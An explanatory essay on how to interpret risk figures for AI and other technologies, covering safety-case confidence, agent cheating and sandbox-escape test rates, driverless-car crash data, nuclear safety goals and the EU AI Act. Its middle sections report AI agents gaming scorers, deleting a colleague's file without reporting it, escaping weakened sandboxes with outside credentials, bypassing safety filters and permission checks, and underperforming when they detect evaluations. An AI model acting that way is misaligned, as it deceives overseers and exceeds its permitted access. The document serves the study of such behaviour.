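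Modern aviation accidents also tend to come from mistaken assumptions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that its software met the specification. Where software contributed to an accident, investigators have traced the problem to faulty safety requirements, as with the 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. Testing software against its specification can't reveal a mistake in the specification, however many tests engineers run.

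### Confidence figures for frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the assessment of confidence among their characteristic features. Some researchers now want to assess confidence in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this on a case for the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", based on the argument that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm.

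They took a small fragment of the argument, which had seven parts that all had to hold, and calculated confidence in the fragment in two ways. One method multiplies the confidence figures for the seven parts, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other, more cautious method adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. With either method, 95 per cent confidence in the fragment required about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. If experts were only 95 per cent sure of each part, confidence in the fragment would be 70 per cent by the first method and 65 per cent by the second. An argument with 50 such parts would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall.

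Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgments about the future. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. But the arguments might share an assumption, for example that the tests showed the model's full ability. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, which could undermine all the arguments at once.

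The individual figures are also subjective. To make them easier to reproduce and inspect, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, and used language models as the experts. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. For instance, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its own chances of solving open mathematics problems were far too high.

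Frontier AI also lacks much of what supports confidence in aircraft. Barrett and colleagues point out that no established standard defines how much safety work is enough for a given level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that nobody understands in detail how the models work, so evaluators have to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which they think "deliver very low confidence". They would rather surround the model with simpler components that block dangerous actions and that engineers can check thoroughly.

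A larger test set would not solve the problem for rare disasters. Kaur considers a test with 100,000 independent prompts, far more than current public test sets contain. If the feared harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean result on that test could not double the odds that the model's actual rate is half the feared one. Kaur concludes that for such harms developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

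If a developer is 95 per cent confident that the risk is acceptable, there is a 5 per cent chance that it isn't, and a decision-maker also needs to know how bad it would then be. Even a well-founded confidence figure doesn't include this. In Bishop and colleagues' formula, the developer has supplied c, the confidence, but not H, the worst-case failure rate if the claim is wrong. For threats to human survival, Bloomfield and Rushby speculatively suggested in 2024 a target failure rate of about 1 in a trillion. If H were 1 in 1,000, a developer would need 99.9999999 per cent confidence in the argument to meet that target.

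Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence, because producing the figures can improve a safety case. They want outsiders to look for flaws, and they want developers to prioritise doubts by how much each one lowers confidence and how much work it would take to resolve. Rough figures may be enough for this, since a part that a developer rates at 70 per cent probably needs attention before one she rates at 95.

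## Does a rate measured in tests hold in ordinary use?

Much of the doubt in such a safety case is about whether test results carry over to real use. Testers of AI agents often deliberately choose conditions unlike real use, because rare misbehaviour could otherwise take a very long time to appear.

One such test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test measures how often agents cheat on tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which the agent had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least,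 in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent.

These are percentages of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal restated them as percentages of scenarios, which can't be right for Astra, because its figure is below 4 per cent and a single scenario out of 25 is 4 per cent. Astra's average could come from one scenario in which it cheated in 20 per cent of runs, and someone whose work resembles that scenario would face a risk 25 times the published figure.

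### Tests that provoke failure

A cheating scenario gives the agent a chance to cheat, but many real tasks don't. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. If an office gave it 1,000 tasks a week and 50 of them offered a comparable chance, it would cheat on about 2, or 0.2 per cent of all its tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work", so even a low rate adds up to frequent dishonesty. That is probably true of a busy agent, but "many times a day" is too vague for calculating a weekly total from the 4.1 per cent rate. TechRadar also asked whether this was "The end of reward hacking?", the technical name for such cheating, although Gray Swan had written that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

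Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should keep an agent away from everything else, and tested its models there in more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

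Most of these tasks could not be completed without leaving the sandbox. In ordinary use, most tasks have a legitimate solution and most sandboxes presumably have fewer flaws, so 3.1 per cent is almost certainly too high an estimate of how often the model escapes there. A reader who sees only a headline may miss this difference. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) could just as well refer to escapes from customers' systems, although the page's summary for search engines adds "in controlled testing".

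Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a figure from actual use for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting helper agents with the permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (a completion is one stretch of text generated by the model). In the weakened sandbox, the same model used outside credentials or files in 21 per cent of scenarios.

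The test rate is more than 2,000 times the rate in use, but the test rate is per task and the rate in use is per completion. If a typical task took 200 completions, 1 bad completion in 10,000 could affect up to 2 per cent of tasks. The monitoring also covered other kinds of misconduct and may have missed some cases. The comparison is a good reason to expect ordinary use to go much better than the sandbox test, but the factor of 2,000 is too unreliable to quote.

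Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Twenty-five scenarios cover few of the situations that agents encounter, and the worst failure may occur in a situation that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers could have repeated the file-deletion scenario any number of times without learning that this might happen.

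The version in use may also differ from the one tested. The sandbox rate fell from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which was released only ten weeks after Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1. An update can also make a model worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Most customers get Claude Fable 5.2 rather than Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when those safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. The 3.1 per cent rate does not apply to that older model.

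A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

### How hard the testers look

A measured cheating rate depends on detection as well as on behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes two searches for cheating by o3, an OpenAI model. On one set of tasks, METR staff first inspected only the runs with suspiciously high scores. Where these contained cheating, they then read every run of the same task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. On another set, perfect scores were too common to indicate cheating, so the staff had a second model flag suspicious runs. Both methods also flagged many innocent runs.

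The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. AISI uses a language model to find these cases and calls its rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some. The American standards agency NIST had people check every case it reported, but it still warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

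The title of The Decoder's article *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives no rate. It would be equally true whether each model tried to cheat once in a thousand runs or in every run. The article reports a more useful warning from AISI that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

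### Right once or right every time

Testers can report very different percentages for the same questions, even when they can mark every answer with certainty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on one try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 right answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

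GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, scoring 97.8 per cent on one try and getting all 16 answers right in 92.4 per cent of families. It therefore failed about 2 per cent of the time, but Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, wrote that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". The 8 per cent is the share of families with at least one wrong answer, as the explanation later in the article implies.

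Astra answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly and got all 16 answers right in 92 per cent of families. If its mistakes fell at random, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70 per cent of families, so its mistakes must cluster in a few of them. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across the models. A firm should therefore expect a lower error rate than the overall one if it uses such a model only on text, and a higher one if it uses the model to read diagrams.

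Someone who asks one question and reads the answer needs the first kind of score. A firm that wants to run the same check all day, with small changes in the input, needs something closer to the second kind. The number 16 is arbitrary, though, and a stricter rule would give a lower score.

Neither score is a success rate for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This excluded every question that all five models always answered correctly, and there must be many of those. The models also had to work without web search or the ability to run code, which many AI products offer. People make mistakes on these "easy" questions too. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is lower than Astra's score.

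### The order of the models and their absolute rates

Many of these problems leave the ranking of models unchanged, because all the models took the same test. If Gray Swan's method missed half of all cheating, the true rates for Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon would be 1.6 and 16 per cent instead of 0.8 and 8.0. If instead only 1 real task in 20 offers a chance to cheat, the published rates would correspond to 0.04 and 0.4 per cent of real tasks. Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra in both cases, although each model's rate is 40 times higher in the first case than in the second.

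When two models' average cheating rates are far apart, the averages alone are enough to show that the ranking doesn't depend on a few odd scenarios. Astra averaged 0.8 per cent across the 25 scenarios, so its rates add up to 20 percentage points, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash add up to 1,570. In the scenarios where Flash cheated no more often than Astra, Flash's rates can total at most 20 points. The other scenarios must account for at least 1,550 points, and each can contribute at most 100, so Flash cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of the 25. The same calculation for Neon (8.0 per cent) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 per cent) guarantees only one scenario in which Neon cheated more often. A buyer whose work differs from Gray Swan's mix of tasks could therefore find that Fable cheats more often than Neon.

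Small differences may also be due to chance. In Anthropic's sandbox test, which had about 1,800 scenarios, the rate was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. That is a difference of about 4 scenarios, which chance could easily produce. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differed by about 650 scenarios, far too many to be due to chance.

Models may rank differently on different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on cheating, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Argon and 2.5 per cent against Carbon. Someone who wants an agent to read emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from someone who wants it to tidy up files.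 Gray Swan's figures for help with chemical weapons count a single attempt, so Neon's 5.7 per cent on that test can't be compared with Carbon's 2.5 per cent.

How testers select questions can also unintentionally bias a ranking. Of the five models that Kelly and colleagues used to pick questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may be harder for Google's and Anthropic's new models than for OpenAI's. This could partly explain Astra's first place, though the scores don't show how much.

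### Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis have a long record of ordinary use, which can be compared with human driving. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the taxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that the cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. The researchers did not have to guess how often each kind of danger arises in real traffic, because the cars were driving in it. But there were still too few serious crashes to estimate the reduction precisely, and deaths are even rarer.

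Crash rates for human drivers are harder to measure. The federal government estimates that roughly a third of injury crashes and 60 per cent of damage-only crashes in America are never reported to the police. A federal order of 2021 required driverless-car companies to report even minor scrapes, so comparing the raw counts would make their cars look worse than they are. Researchers can add an estimate of the unreported human crashes, but if it is too high, the driverless cars will look safer than they are. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, since few of them go unreported.

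People also disagree about which crashes should count against a car. In September 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, said that over their first million driverless miles its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human taxi drivers, and 94 per cent fewer in which the Cruise car was the main contributor. The second figure seems fairer, because many crashes happen when another driver runs into a stationary car, but responsibility can be shared. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver caused the first impact, but the Cruise car made her injuries worse. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month.

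Insurance claims are another way to count crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, and found 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Using claims avoids the gaps in police records, but the count then depends on the rules about who has to pay.

Some dangerous driving causes no crash or claim. By late 2025 Austin's school district had counted about twenty times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, and in December the company recalled its software to fix the problem. These incidents were good evidence of a fault, but they left the injury rate unchanged because no child was hurt.

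The choice of roads also affects the result. Waymo's public service did not use motorways until November 2025, so its researchers left motorway crashes out of the human figure. That made the comparison fair, but it did not cover high-speed traffic, and it covered little snow because of the four cities involved. Even within a city, the average crash rate for all human drivers includes those in quiet suburbs, so it may be too low for a taxi that works mostly downtown, where people crash more often.

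For years the US Department of Transportation made the misleading claim that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes, and supporters of driverless cars treated this as the share the technology could prevent. The figure came from a survey in which investigators identified the last event in the chain that led to each crash. The survey report warned that this event was not necessarily the cause. For example, a driver may brake too late partly because the road is badly lit. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called on the department to stop using the number. Even if human error did cause 94 per cent of crashes, a driverless car could make mistakes of its own, such as driving on with a pedestrian underneath it.

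## What can a regulator do with a probability of harm?

To decide whether to license driverless cars, a regulator needs a threshold as well as a crash rate. The clerk with the invoices could calculate her threshold from what each kind of mistake would cost her firm, but a regulator's mistakes affect strangers. She has to weigh the injuries they would suffer if she is too lenient against the loss of a useful product if she is too strict. No calculation can decide how much each should count, so somebody has to choose a number and defend it, as American nuclear regulators did in 1986.

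### A safety goal for nuclear power

That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set goals for how much risk a nuclear plant may add for people living nearby. In the NRC's summary, the average neighbour's chance of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the chance of dying in other accidents. A second goal sets the same 0.1 per cent limit for deaths from cancer. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts the first goal to a limit of 5 in 10 million a year for people living within a mile of the site.

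This limit specifies an event (a prompt death), a reference class (people living near the plant) and an exposure (one year), all of which "99 per cent safe" leaves out. A plant meets the goal if its estimated risk is 1 in 10 million a year, but not if it is 1 in a million. A plant that misses the goal doesn't have to close, because the goals were never a regulation. They mainly shaped the guidelines that the NRC uses when deciding whether to require changes at existing plants.

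The goals limit the average risk over a year. The NRC (1998) noted that a plant's risk can be substantially higher during short, temporary states, and that a separate goal for those periods might be appropriate. Suppose a plant's risk is normally half the limit, but rises to 50 times its normal level for five days a year. Its yearly average is then about 4 in 10 million, which meets the goal, although the risk during those five days is 25 times the limit. The NRC also cited Chernobyl as evidence that an accident can affect society in a major way by damaging the environment. Both goals count only deaths, so a plant could meet them even if an accident would leave a nearby town uninhabitable.

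### Three ways to combine probability with severity

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the 5 in 10 million. It defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating it in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines. Yet several of the Act's rules depend on such a calculation. A company whose system falls in a listed high-risk field can avoid that classification if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Commission must compare risks when it adds a new use to the list.

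Whoever calculates the risk must first choose which event to assess. One social media post may have only a tiny chance of affecting a reader's mental health, but the risk can be high for someone who reads thousands of them. Gasiola and colleagues then discuss three ways to combine the event's probability with its severity. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the two. In the second, the regulator assesses severity first and estimates probabilities only for systems that could do grave harm, though it could also start with probability. The third, a balancing analysis, also includes a system's benefits and the costs of regulating it.

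Three invented systems show how much the choice matters.

| System | Chance of an incident in a year | People harmed in an incident | Average number harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a power grid | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Screens job applicants | 1 in 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Sorts patients by urgency | 1 in 25 | 900 | 36 |

A regulator who uses expected risk, with a limit of 10 people harmed a year, will class the applicant and patient systems as high-risk. A severity-first regulator who ignores incidents that harm fewer than 1,000 people will consider only the grid controller. A probability-first regulator who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 20 will consider only the applicant system. A company that may choose among these rules can therefore always keep its system out of the high-risk category.

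Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a balancing analysis that puts severity first. Expected risk, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, can't by itself explain some of the Act's bans. For example, with some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, however small the chance of harm. It also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is the same. A balancing analysis can explain that exception, but it requires more estimates than calculating expected risk does, and many of them would come from the company that wants its system in a lower risk category.

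The table also treats all harms alike, but the Act can't, because it covers damage to fundamental rights as well as injuries. An EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but nobody has a price for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness, as courts do when deciding that one right outweighs another. A severity-first rule needs only a ranking, but calculating expected risk requires a number for each harm.

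### When no data looks like no risk

Rare harms are hard to measure. A company might have to search billions of records to find them, and some, such as someone using an AI system to build a biological weapon, may never have happened. If a company uses the observed frequency as the probability, any harm it has not seen gets a probability of 0, and multiplying that by any severity gives 0. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to collect as little data as possible. They call it "risk hacking" when a company picks whichever reading of the law's terms suits it.

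Suppose two companies run identical chatbots, which give dangerous advice in 10 of every million conversations. Company A reviews 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no dangerous advice, a result it would get 99 times in 100. Company B reviews 500,000 and finds 5 cases. Each company then estimates in three ways how many conversations per million contain dangerous advice.

| | Company A | Company B |
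|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 10 |
| Bayesian estimate, starting with all rates equally plausible | about 1,000 | 12 |
| 95 per cent upper confidence bound | about 3,000 | about 21 |

Company A seems safer by observed frequency, but it hardly looked for harm. The other two estimates reverse the order because they account for harm it could have missed.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. A regulator who received all three rows would see that company B's figures roughly agree, while company A's range from zero to 3,000. If she compared the upper bound with her limit, company A would have a good reason to review more conversations. She should announce in advance that she will use the upper bound, or companies will argue for whichever row favours them. Several estimates can still share a flaw. If company A had reviewed only conversations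 about cooking, all its figures could be too low.

### A score of 0.18 and a limit of 0.25

The organisation in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that accepts a risk score of 0.18 because its limit is 0.25 is an invented example, meant only to illustrate statistical reasoning, but a real company could easily submit something similar. A regulator who received it would have to ask:

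- What does the score count, among which cases and over how much use? If it is a point on a scale, what rate of harm corresponds to 0.18, and what rate to 0.25?
- How much data is behind it? If 0.18 means 9 failures in 50 tests, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.29, which is over the limit. With 90 failures in 500 tests it is about 0.21.
- How did the organisation combine test results with field data, and did it choose the formula before it saw them?
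- Does the score give extra weight to severe failures, or could many harmless results hide one?
- Who chose 0.25, for what reason, and who will suffer if it is too high?
- Which version of the system does the score describe, and which changes would require new tests?

The paper recommends much of this. For arguments based on thresholds, it recommends that developers carry the uncertainty through the calculation, examine worst cases, justify their choice of thresholds and declare in advance how they will combine measurements. It also calls for an independent review. The example meets none of these conditions.

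The paper's more informative example is a real government pilot, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of the two people who assess each supplier's bid. Pairs of human reviewers had been inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for a human and the AI, and the limit was 5 per cent. A regulator can at least understand what these figures measure, but the limit is ambiguous. The paper applies it to the "residual risk of decision inconsistency", but its formula limits the difference between the two rates. Under the formula, a human and the AI could be inconsistent up to 8 per cent of the time and still pass. Consistency also doesn't prove that the assessments are right, because a human and an AI that both favour well-written bids will often agree on the wrong supplier.

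### Putting numbers on the risk from frontier AI

Companies that build frontier models have published their own thresholds, mostly for what a model can do rather than for the harm it may cause. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that the thresholds for cyberattacks generally lacked probabilities. Many refer to "meaningful" or "significant" help for attackers without defining it. Companies also tend to compare a new model with earlier AI models, which can make a growing danger seem normal. If each of ten successive models helps attackers 10 per cent more than the last, each increase looks small, but the tenth model gives 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first.

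A few thresholds do contain numbers. The AI company Magic set one at a tenfold drop in what it costs an expert attacker to discover unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later removed that figure.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose estimating the harm itself, in six steps:

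1. Choose a representative set of scenarios, such as a criminal gang attacking small firms with ransomware.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, largely from past incidents.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, such as scores on a set of hacking tasks.
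5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could do a given task.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

Suppose that 100 gangs each make 5 attempts a year, that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $51 million. A regulator could not calculate this increase from a test score for the AI's hacking ability alone.

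The method preserves disagreement between experts instead of averaging their estimates. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how sure she is that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and uses only her estimates. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1 per cent chance of success and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 10 per cent chance. The first predicts 1 successful attack and the second 100. Averaging each quantity first would give 550 attacks at 5.5 per cent, or about 30 successes. That would meet a limit of 40, although the average of the two predictions is about 50.

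Murray and colleagues' main argument for numbers is that events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, someone will have to re-examine the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may have estimates of the number of attackers that differ by a factor of 100, and may discover this only when they have to write those estimates down.

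The main objection is that the results look far more exact than they are. If each of the four quantities in the ransomware example could be twice or half its estimate, the $10 million could be anything from about $600,000 to $160 million. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk if rare attacks can do enormous damage. The method also ignores some connections between the quantities. For example, more criminals will probably try an attack once it succeeds more often. There is little data on actual harm from AI to check the results against, and the scenarios don't add up to a total risk that a regulator could compare with a limit.

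Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and ran into some of these problems. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they estimated the effect of AI on one of the kinds of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

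The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts to produce estimates for all nine kinds of attack. On the attack that human experts also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The imaginary experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, so a regulator who took their agreement as a sign of precision could be confident in a figure that was much too low. According to the models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

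That advice seems right for any decision that depends on a narrow margin. But if the limit were $500 million, a range of $600,000 to $160 million would be precise enough, provided the model had not left out something important. The figures may also help a regulator decide which defence to fund first, because an error that affects two options equally won't change their ranking.

Murray and colleagues' simulations use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects with probabilities attached. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool for setting thresholds, partly because analysts can update it with new evidence, such as a new model's better results on hacking tests. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts often disagree about the threats, and that some threats may be exaggerated in industry reports to increase sales. Even a perfect network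 would not show how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society rather than statistics. People whose hospital might lose its computer records did not choose that risk and have little influence over the companies that create it.

### What accuracy leaves out in public services

Much of the AI that public bodies use only sorts or summarises information, so its developers are more likely to report an accuracy rate than a probability of harm. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much one can conclude from such a rate. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from MPs to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed, for example, in whether the instructions included sample answers. Yorke compared the results with labels assigned by people.

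The setups' accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. One MP had asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five setups labelled this question law and crime, as the human coders had, and three labelled it social welfare. The same five topics were the most common in every setup, but the top two swapped places in three of them. An official could use any of the setups to learn roughly what MPs cared about, but not to allocate money by each topic's exact share of the questions.

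When Yorke reran the default setup unchanged, about 3 per cent of the labels changed on average, so most of the variation probably came from differences between the setups. However, Yorke ran the repeats months later, and the model may have changed by then. Agreement between setups did not guarantee accuracy either. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but the eight setups used the same model, so their labels were not independent evidence.

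A developer could also raise the accuracy rate without improving the tool. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, though none of its labels had changed. If a regulator required 75 per cent, the tool would fail when tested on the full set of questions and pass when tested on the selected ones. The higher figure would be fair if people handled the disputed questions, but misleading if the tool labelled those too, because it was right on only about 40 per cent of them.

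Public bodies often promise that a person will check uncertain results. Yorke tried a rule that sends any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of answers, depending on the setup. It was useful with the default setup, where it flagged 36 per cent of answers and 83.6 per cent of the rest were correct. It was nearly useless in the setup where the model reasoned step by step before answering and only 0.9 per cent of answers were flagged. In that setup, the program may have read the score before the model had reached its answer. A regulator who knows only that "a human reviews uncertain cases" can't tell which of these systems she is approving.

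Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents. They generally call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices to the organisations. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but lets the developers choose both. One British testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. None of the passages Yorke compared specifically addresses the effect of leaving out disputed cases.

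Yorke accepts that different services need different standards, but wants organisations to justify their choices in a short record. The record would state what the system is for, which version and setup they tested, which cases they left out, how individual results changed between setups, and which properties nobody tested. It would also include the rule for sending cases to a human and the name of whoever is responsible for the assessment. The experiment covered only one task and one fairly old model, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Yorke has not tested whether such a record would improve decisions.

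## Are words such as "low risk" understood better than numbers?

Yorke's proposed record would give a regulator figures to question, but many assessments give only a word or phrase, such as "unlikely" or "low risk". Psychologists call these verbal probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence officers discovered that even the people who choose such words can badly misunderstand one another.

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found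 that they had all approved the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds, with figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Their first table had 11 levels, but they decided that intelligence evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. The shorter table has no phrase for a danger with a 15 per cent chance. They also reserved the unmodified word "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate.

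Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts to put percentages on 41 expressions. Nine in ten placed "probably" within 10 points of 75 per cent, and eight in ten placed "unlikely" within 10 points of 20. The analysts agreed much less about "possibly" and "serious possibility". The most common figure for "possibly" was 50 per cent, so many of them took it to mean even odds, although Kent wanted the word to imply no odds at all. Some words evidently work fairly well among colleagues, but agreement is harder to achieve among the public.

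### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses seven phrases for probability and publishes a definition of each. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at an American university sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the scientists had meant. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table gives the median answers.

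| Phrase | Panel's definition | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent, which the scientists can hardly have intended. Having the key made little difference. Participants also gave the lowest and highest values they thought the scientists might have meant. Among participants with the key, 13.5 per cent of these ranges fell wholly within the panel's definition, compared with 6 per cent among those without it.

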